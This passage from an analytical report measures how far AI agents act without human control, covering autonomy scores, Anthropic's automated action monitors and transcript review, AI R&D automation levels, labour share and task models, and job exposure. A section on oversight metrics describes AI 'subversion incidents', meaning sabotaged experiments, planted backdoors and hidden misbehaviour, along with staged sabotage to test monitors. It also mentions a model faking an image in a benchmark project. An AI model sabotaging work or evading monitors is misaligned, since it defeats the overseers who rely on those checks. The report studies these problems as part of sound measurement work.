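Autonomy and risk scores often diverge. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, although Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Hiding code to steal access keys had the highest average risk among the published examples, at 6.0, but Anthropic believes many cases of this kind were security tests. Claude had no fixed criteria for each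 score, so the numbers are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any one action is.

Anthropic estimates that about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A human in the loop did not necessarily approve anything, however. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Some involvement could also be missed, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the records that Anthropic can see.

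Human involvement was also less common in harder tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks involve so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical.

The 0.8% is small partly because the denominator includes every action an agent takes. If a coding agent edits files 200 times and then emails the result to a customer, only one of its 201 actions, or 0.5%, is irreversible, even though every job it does ends in an irreversible action. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 tool calls, and their importance depends on what they were and who checked them. The published percentages could be the same whether a person was involved in every irreversible action or in none. The share of irreversible actions that a person approved beforehand would be a more useful indicator.

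Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells agents and would bear some of the cost of an approval rule, but its argument has merit if people who receive frequent requests start approving them without reading. Its proposal would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector can easily check that a product has an approval step but would find it much harder to establish that someone could have stopped a particular action in time.

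Independent data on agents' actions are scarce because AI companies and their customers hold the logs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, the program that controls the agent, without running it. An outsider with access to the code could then see whether the agent has to wait for approval before it acts, but not whether anyone reads the approval requests.

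### When software does the approving

Anthropic released figures about its own agents in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It checked more than 1 billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

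A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts were flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. About one transcript in every one to two million therefore reached a person this way. Employees also see agents' work as they use it, so this review is only part of human oversight at Anthropic.

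All of these actions were checked, almost all of them by software. A person could not have reviewed a billion decisions in a month, so people control agents at this scale mainly by designing the monitor and choosing what it blocks. It is hard to judge how well this works from the number of blocked actions without knowing how many actions are harmful. The monitor might be catching nearly all harmful actions if they make up one in 50,000, but at most about a fifth if they make up one in 10,000.

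### Why writing the code differs from leading the work

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents, and a loss of human control over how they develop AI would have consequences well beyond the companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

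This figure is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the attribution system has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

As with decisions, AI's share of code can rise because the total has grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's output in 2024. Some of that remainder is automatically generated, so engineers may well be writing less code themselves.

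Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a six-level automation scale, from AL0 to AL5, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The shares below come from the figures for August 2026 that Mint and Raj report in *AI is now building AI*. The shares for AL3 and the lower levels are calculated by subtraction.

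| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement to less than collaboration | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works autonomously, from finding the problem to deploying the solution | none |

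In February, the share at AL4 was under 1%. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The models may misjudge how much direction a person gave, particularly if the person gave it in an unrecorded conversation.

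The rise from 1% to 26% also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a small reduction in how closely people directed them could have moved a large share of the work into AL4. The distribution of tasks within each level would show whether people had handed over a lot of discretion or only a little.

Claude can write all of a program's code without leading the work. If an engineer chooses a feature, specifies how it should function and corrects Claude along the way, Claude's share of the output may be 100%, but the task belongs at AL3. Claude can also lead work that produces little code. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little other guidance, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about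 two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. Claude chose most of the steps that led to the fix, but the fix may have added almost nothing to a count of lines.

Neither percentage strictly measures AI's share of decisions, because a task at AL4 still has a supervisor, who may examine the result closely or barely look at it. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude.ai. People had missed these bugs, so automated review can strengthen oversight. But if people come to rely on it, one AI system will often approve another's work, and both may miss some of the same errors.

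People still choose most of the goals. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, researchers chose an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude agents then designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, compared with 23% for two human researchers over about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the result is better evidence of how much execution people can hand over than of how close the problem is to a solution.

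Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over some decisions about the direction of work. Its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a person had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to the person's choice in 64% of cases. That sample included only moments where the person had gone wrong. On 127 moments where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Handing over all such decisions would therefore discard many good human choices, though researchers who could tell which of their own choices were weak would benefit from asking a model.

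### Faster code and slower research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are much lower than the growth in code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspected that this was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate of about 1.55 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

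Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reaches a higher figure. He calculates that an eightfold increase in code implies that researchers' effective output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That may not be true, since Anthropic itself says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

A simple calculation shows how far the two can diverge. If a researcher spends a fraction *f* of the working week on coding and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is:

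1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If researchers spend half their week coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, their whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also uses to explain why human review now delays its code. The formula doesn't account for the further gains researchers can make by rearranging their work to use more code now that it is faster to write.

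OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. As long as only people can do those tasks, the company depends on those people, and this dependence is one of the sources of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. So Claude could write nearly all the code while the remaining researchers became more powerful, each directing many agents.

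### Metrics that bear on human control

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking that automation. It defines oversight of research as the extent to which people understand the research and exercise informed control over it. It distinguishes the oversight people can perform (capacity), the oversight they actually perform (achieved) and the oversight the work requires (demand). The oversight gap is the difference between demand and achieved oversight. Capacity alone does not close the gap, because a company with plenty of expert reviewers can still skip the review to save time.

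Ten of the 14 metrics bear on at least one of these quantities.

| Metric | Capacity | Achieved | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether monitoring catches staged sabotage | ✓ | | |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | ✓ | | |
| Number and performance of researchers | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Researchers' use of time | | ✓ | |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | | ✓ | ✓ |
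| AI-only teams compared with human and mixed teams | | | ✓ |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | | | ✓ |
| Incidents in which AI subverts research | | | ✓ |
| Lists of actions that AI may take, with the approval required | | | ✓ |

The remaining four track the extent of automation or the pace of progress: AI's scores on research tasks, improvements in computing efficiency, how computing power is divided among activities, and the capital share of research spending.

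The capital share is the fraction of research and development spending that goes to computing. As AI takes over work from people, more of the budget should go to computing and less to salaries. The share is easy to calculate because companies already keep the accounts, but it can also rise for other reasons. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75%. If it then adds a $4 billion training run, the share rises to 83%, even if the same people make the same decisions.

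How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of human control. Software would sort what is on each researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, directing AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing time has to be compared with the amount of output to review, because oversight can weaken even as reviewing time rises. If a researcher's reviewing time doubles while the output grows eightfold, the time spent on each piece falls to a quarter of what it was. The software would not measure how hard anyone is concentrating, and employees may object to the tracking.

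Subversion incidents are attempts by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, putting a backdoor into code or hiding its own misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how they discovered each incident, how severe it was and whether it seemed deliberate or came from a misunderstood instruction. A rising count could mean that AI systems are behaving worse or that detection is improving. Companies can help distinguish the two by staging sabotage attempts and measuring how many their monitors catch. If monitors catch half of the staged attempts and the company records 20 real ones, the true number may be around 40. This estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to spot as staged ones, which may be optimistic.

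The proposal that comes closest to measuring AI's share of decisions is a survey attached to high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or deploying a model. The people responsible would report whether AI had drawn up the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes, and how they had overseen it. If the company built these questions into its existing sign-off process, it would get answers while memories were fresh. But staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers would reveal a lot about company strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for this metric and for subversion incidents, computing use and the capital share.

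Permission lists can't replace such a survey because they record only the rules. A list may require a person to approve every change to production code, but the person may approve changes without looking at them. Defect records would help reveal this if they showed which AI outputs a person had reviewed and which later turned out to be faulty. If reviewed and unreviewed outputs of similar difficulty had the same rate of faults after release, the review would be adding little. The comparison has to account for difficulty because people tend to review the riskiest work most carefully.

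Along with the index and the monitoring data, Anthropic reported in September that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July. Its counts of blocked actions and escalated transcripts measure how active the monitoring is, but not how much misbehaviour it misses. Measuring missed misbehaviour would require staged sabotage or a later search for defects.

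Outside researchers have had limited success checking such claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It found that the staff survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. The public has even less evidence about companies that grant no such access.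 *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

Better reporting would not remove the delay in measurement. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. If people's last task were to choose the direction of research, handing it to AI could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Similarly, an unweighted share of decisions barely changes when AI takes over a major decision.

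## Labour share, capital share and automated tasks

National accounts cover whole economies, whereas AI companies' records cover only their own customers and staff. The accounts also go back far enough to show what was normal before AI. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, is the figure in them most directly relevant to gradual disempowerment. If it falls, that may mean the economy depends less on people's work, whichever company's software replaced them.

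### How statisticians calculate the labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labour share by dividing what businesses outside farming pay for labour by the value of what they produce. Pay includes bonuses and employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. The income of the self-employed is harder to divide. A plumber who owns her van, for example, earns money from both her work and her equipment. The bureau assumes that her work earns as much per hour as an employee's. If businesses produce $100 billion and pay their employees $50 billion, and the self-employed work a tenth as many hours as employees, the bureau adds $5 billion for the self-employed and gets a labour share of 55%. If it treated all their income as profit, the share would be 50%.

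Most of the remainder goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. The remainder also includes depreciation, the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete, which matters for AI because its chips lose value within a few years. If labour receives $55 billion of the $100 billion and depreciation takes $15 billion, labour's share is 55% of total income and about 65% of income after depreciation is subtracted. If labour's pay then falls to $52 billion while depreciation rises to $20 billion, labour's share of total income drops to 52%, but its share after depreciation stays at about 65%. Labour's pay and owners' net income both fall in this example because more of the total goes to replacing equipment.

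The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated the US labour share at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The share was above 60% in 2000, and most of the fall since then came before the release of ChatGPT. Economists have blamed offshoring, earlier automation, the growth of dominant firms and changes in how the accounts treat software. The record low is therefore weak evidence that AI is reducing the labour share. A faster fall than before, concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would be stronger evidence.

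### Why wages give people influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people partly because it depends on them. Wages are a rough measure of that dependence. An employer who needs a worker has to pay her, and has a reason to listen if she threatens to leave. She then influences what firms produce by choosing where to spend her pay. She also pays tax. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and much of that comes from wages.

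People can also buy goods and pay taxes with capital income, so a falling labour share does not necessarily reduce their influence as consumers and taxpayers. The effect depends largely on who owns the capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of shares, according to the Federal Reserve, whereas most households have had someone in work. Even if everyone owned an equal stake, people whose labour was no longer needed would lose the leverage of being able to withhold it, and they could not replace that leverage by selling their shares to one another.

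The labour share also doesn't show how pay is divided among workers. If a firm dismisses ten clerks who earn $100,000 each and pays one engineer an extra $1 million, its labour share stays the same, even though ten people have lost their bargaining power and one has gained a great deal of it.

### When machines do nine tasks in ten

Economists use the task model to work out when AI taking over most tasks would mean that most income goes to AI's owners. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, in which firms choose whether a machine or a person does each task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied a more general version to AI.

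Suppose that production consists of many equally important tasks. Capital does a share β of them and people do the rest. If the amounts of capital (K) and labour (L) are spread evenly over their tasks, each automated task gets K/β and each human task gets L/(1−β). Output is then:

Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is above zero, the tasks are good substitutes. When it is below zero, they are complements, as in a restaurant where more tables are of little use without more cooks. If markets are competitive, each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would add to output, and the ratio of capital income to labour income is:

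(β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

In Zeira's case, ρ is 0 and the ratio is β/(1−β). Once machines do 90% of tasks, labour's share is 10%, however much capital there is.

The result is very different if tasks are complements. With β at 0.9 and ρ at −1, the first part of the ratio is 9², or 81, and the second is 1 divided by K/L. With 81 units of capital per unit of labour, the two parts cancel out and labour receives half of all income. With 729 units, capital earns a ninth as much as labour, so labour's share is 90%. The table shows both cases for one unit of labour and adds a third in which machines take over most of the remaining tasks.

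| Tasks automated (β) | Capital per unit of labour | Output | Labour income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 729 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| 99% | 729 | 692 | 48 | 7% |

Machines do nine in ten tasks in both the first and second rows, but in the second row capital is so plentiful that the human tasks are the bottleneck. Output can't exceed 100 however many machines there are, so firms bid up wages. Labour's income more than triples, and capital's income falls from 25 to 9. In the third row, machines have taken over most of the remaining human tasks. Output is nearly eight times as high as in the second row, but labour earns less, both in absolute terms and as a share of output.

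The labour share can therefore be high despite extensive automation, and a little more automation can make it low. If all the capital were AI and every task involved one decision of equal weight, AI's decision share would be 90% in both of the first two rows, even though the economy would depend on people far more in the second. The labour share would reflect that difference, but it could not be used to predict the change in the third row.

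If tasks are good substitutes, more capital reduces labour's share. With ρ at 0.5 and β still at 0.9, labour's share is 3.6% with 81 units of capital per unit of labour and 1.2% with 729. Economists can estimate ρ from past data, but nobody knows whether it will stay the same when capital can write and plan. The model also assumes that displaced workers can move freely into the remaining tasks. If those tasks need surgeons and the displaced workers are translators, the surgeons may receive most of labour's share.

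Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks to the model. Automation displaces labour from old tasks while new tasks appear in which people have an advantage, and labour's share depends on which happens faster. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work published with the platform Upwork in November 2026, offers some support for this. It found that demand for freelancers was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. However, OpenAI sells AI, and clients who ask for AI work may have had larger budgets anyway.

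### How many tasks are exposed

National accounts contain no figure for β. The nearest substitutes are exposure measures, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is seen doing. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known theoretical measure in 2023. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time the task takes at the same quality. This is a lenient test of automation, because a task can meet it even if a worker still does part of the task.

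Observed exposure counts only the tasks that people already use AI for, so it depends on how many people have adopted AI and whose logs the researchers have. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) refined the measure by weighting each task by its importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeded at it. If a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks and a model could speed up seven of them, theoretical exposure is 70%. If usage data show people giving Claude three of the ten, observed exposure is 30%, and if Claude succeeds at those three 60% of the time, the weighted figure is 18%. On the weighted measure, Claude was proficient in large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database architecture.

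In a user survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked people what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own now, and what share it would be able to do in a year. People chose from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all", and the researchers converted each band to a percentage using its midpoint.

| Measure | What it counts | How it compared with what workers reported |
|---|---|---|
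| Theoretical exposure | Tasks a language model could do in principle | Higher |
| Observed exposure | Tasks people already do with Claude | Lower |
| Reported exposure | Tasks workers say AI could do alone today | – |
| Anticipated exposure | Tasks workers expect AI to do alone in 12 months | Higher |

Occupations with high theoretical or observed exposure also tended to have high reported exposure, but the levels differed between measures. Reported exposure may have exceeded observed exposure partly because the survey reached people who use AI more than their colleagues do, and partly because individual workers don't do every task in their occupation's official description.

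Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The expected increase was about the same for software engineers as for construction managers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people expect broad progress, but the format of the question may partly explain the similarity. If the bands are equally wide, anyone who moves up one band adds the same number of percentage points, whatever their job.

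People with at least 15 years of experience put AI's current share of their tasks about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Experienced workers may well do more of this work, but they also have more reason to believe that their expertise is hard to replace. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations for their lower estimates.

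Human influence can depend more on which tasks remain than on how many are automated. Appel and colleagues worked out what would be left of some jobs without the tasks people already give Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payment collection. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations and dealings with stakeholders. Both occupations would count as exposed, but only property managers would keep most of their decisions.

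### Testing AI on paid work

Exposure measures infer what AI can do from task descriptions, logs or opinions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real projects, such as a product design, an architectural plan or an animated advertisement, most of which came from freelancers on Upwork. The agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators compared the results. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the evaluators judged the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

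The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and cost nearly $144,000 in total. The table gives the highest score at each of four points. Its last row comes from *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a report published by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date | Leading system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
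| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was second in November, with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was third, with 20.8%, a difference of one project out of 240. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points either way. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be sampling noise.

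Better models may not account for all of the rise, because the agents also received more support. When the index launched, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work so that the first could revise it. The centre, a nonprofit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, wanted to avoid understating what the models could do. Running the 2025 models with the same support would show how much of the rise came from better models.

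Human evaluators are a strength of the index. The centre built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that its evaluators, who decide by majority vote in groups of three, agreed 94.4% of the time.

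The automation rate also gives every project the same weight, so it can differ a lot from the share of value automated, just as a simple count of decisions can differ from a weighted share. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and if Fable 5.2's 99 successes all came from that cheaper half, they would represent at most 14% of the total value. The successes probably didn't all come from that half, because the centre found in July that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

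The 41.3% figure does not cover all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to clients, results that take time to appear (such as a better ranking in search engines) and back-end programming. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply the automation of whole professions. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tried out models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so a model can match professionals on many separate commissions and still fall short of that standard.

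The index measures AI capability, so its result would be the same even if no client ever hired an AI. If clients did, the effect on control would differ between clients and freelancers. A client who commissions a logo from a freelancer already leaves most of the design choices to the freelancer. If she gives the same brief to Claude instead, she keeps as much say as before, but the freelancer loses the fee and those design choices.

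### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were already replacing people, the effects might appear first among beginners, whose work tends to consist of well-defined tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for these effects in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work, as classified in Anthropic's usage data.

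By late 2022, interest rates had also risen sharply, technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a US tax change had made software development more expensive. The economists compared workers within the same firm, which rules out any shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally, and they got similar results when they excluded technology firms. A shock that hit only junior staff in exposed jobs could still explain the gap. For example, firms short of money might stop hiring trainees, who at first cost more than they produce, in the occupations where training takes longest.

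Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no comparable effect on pay or hours in Danish records up to 2024. They studied all workers in 11 exposed occupations, so a loss among beginners might not have shown up in the average. Danish employers may also have reacted more slowly.

Dutch figures from 2026 show how hard it is to separate any effect of AI on self-employment from other causes. Welingelichte Kringen, citing the national statistics office, reports that the Netherlands had 1.2 million self-employed people without staff, 62,000 (5%) fewer than a year earlier. Among young people in creative and language occupations, the number fell by about 15%, from 13,000 to 11,000. But the main cause of the overall fall was stricter enforcement against employers who pass off staff as freelancers. Young translators and designers may have been more likely to have such arrangements, and the statistics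 office does not say whether AI played a part.

Asking employers or workers about causes has its own problems. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the wage loss per person in each US state from average salaries and the job cuts that companies attribute to AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. Such counts also miss vacancies that nobody advertised and jobs that AI created elsewhere.

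In Anthropic's survey, 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the normal US rate of job loss. When asked why, 38% of that group mentioned AI, or about 4% of all respondents. Since most respondents had secure professional jobs, the 10% figure may still reflect unusual worry.

The evidence is consistent with AI reducing the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but doesn't yet establish it. If it is happening, the labour share would barely move at first, because beginners earn little. The longer-term harm could be larger, because if fewer beginners are hired today, fewer people would have the expertise to supervise AI in 20 years.

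### Surveys of firms and AI's size relative to GDP

Official surveys provide the broadest count of businesses that use AI, but they measure only adoption, and their results depend on how the questions are worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Just under 4% of firms said yes in autumn 2023 and roughly 10% two years later. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 17%. Much of that increase came from the broader wording, which also counted, for example, firms that used AI only to write job advertisements.

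These percentages also count every firm equally, whatever its size. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large businesses the figure was 55%. Since a large business employs many more people than a small one, the share of employees whose firm uses AI is well above 20%. Even that share would not measure what the AI does or whether anyone checks it.

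The ratio of AI revenue to GDP is close to the AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues propose, but adding up revenues can count the same spending several times, while GDP counts it once. Suppose a customer pays $100 to a software company, which pays $60 of it to an AI developer, which pays $40 to a data centre. The three companies' revenues add up to $200, but their contribution to GDP is only $100. National accounts also don't list AI as a recipient of income. Income from AI goes to the people and firms that own it, so a statistician would have to estimate which part of their profits came from AI.

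Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of how much work AI does, because AI can be so cheap. If an AI completed all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index and used its full $150 budget on each, it would do all of the work for $36,000, a quarter of what the freelancers charged. If AI prices then halved, AI's revenue would also halve, even though no work had returned to people.

Investment is a flawed measure for a different reason, which is that companies build data centres for the demand they expect. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Much of the equipment was imported, which reduces the net effect on GDP, and the category includes far more than AI. Figures like these show how much the economy's growth depends on a bet on AI, and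 that dependence gives AI companies leverage over governments, but the figures don't measure decisions that AI has already taken over.

Spending *by* AI would be more informative than spending *on* AI. One company could pay millions for a model that only drafts emails, while another pays a few dollars a month for an agent that places all its orders. Tracking unsupervised AI spending, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would identify the second company. Payment records could show how much agents spend if firms gave their agents separate accounts.

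### When income and control separate

The labour share measures income, and people can lose control while keeping their income. For example, a town's residents might jointly own an automated warehouse where nobody works, and all live on the dividends while AI systems choose the suppliers, the prices and the next investment. If the residents understood these choices and could replace the systems, they would lose little control even though the labour share was zero. If they only received the money, income statistics would be the same, but the residents would resemble the citizens of a rentier state, whose comfort depends on decisions they don't make.

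People can also lose income while other people keep control. When a supermarket installs self-service tills, it needs fewer cashiers, but its managers still decide what to sell and at what price. The cashiers lose influence to the managers and shareholders, and the labour share falls, but no consequential decision passes to a machine. Much of the fall in the US labour share since 2000 must have been of this kind, because few companies then had software that could run any part of the business by itself. The capital share of an AI company's research budget can mislead in the same way.

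The labour share can even rise as control passes to AI. In the task model, people earn 90% of income when they do the scarce tenth of the tasks, and those tasks need not involve any decisions. People might earn high wages for lifting boxes, calming patients or repairing machines while following instructions from software. These workers would have power, since they could stop the economy by refusing to work. To use that power for more than higher pay, they would need to understand what the software was doing and agree on what they wanted instead.

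## Automated decisions in business and finance

The people who receive income from an activity may not control it, so researchers also need data on who makes decisions. In business and finance, those data come from surveys of managers, regulators' surveys of firms, and records of individual decisions. Surveys of managers cost little to run, but their results are easy to misread.

### What managers say about layoffs

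In July 2026, the website ResumeTemplates surveyed 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. According to its report, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, 59% used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 43% had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision without human review. The survey led to headlines such as IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms*.

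ResumeTemplates does not state which managers the 43% refers to. IBTimes UK takes it as a share of the 59%, or about 250 managers, which is 25% of the sample. HR Dive, a trade publication, takes it as a share of all managers, which would mean that 430 of the 590 who used AI for layoffs, or 73%, had let it decide alone. The original report's phrase "2 in 5 managers" favours 43% of the sample, but 25% is the more cautious figure to quote.

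Both figures cover only US managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff, because ResumeTemplates accepted no other respondents. A 2025 survey by a similar website, Resume Builder, also included managers who didn't use AI. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) reports that 65% of its 1,342 respondents used AI at work, and that 94% of those, or 61% of the sample, used it for decisions about the people who reported to them. If 61% of managers also did so in 2026, the 25% would be about 15% of all managers.

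The two surveys aren't reliable evidence of a decline, however. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* found that 66% of the managers who used AI to manage people used it to determine layoffs. The survey a year later excluded smaller companies, and its 59% refers to AI that helps with the decision.

The survey also doesn't measure the share of layoffs that AI decides. Suppose each of the 1,000 managers lays off 10 people, and 250 of them let AI decide at least one of those layoffs. If AI decides one layoff for each of the 250, its share is 250 of 10,000 layoffs, or 2.5%. If it decides all of their layoffs, its share is 25%, but the managers' survey answers would be the same.

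ResumeTemplates also found that 91% of managers would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But managers can't disagree with a recommendation they haven't read, so this doesn't protect employees whose cases nobody reviewed.

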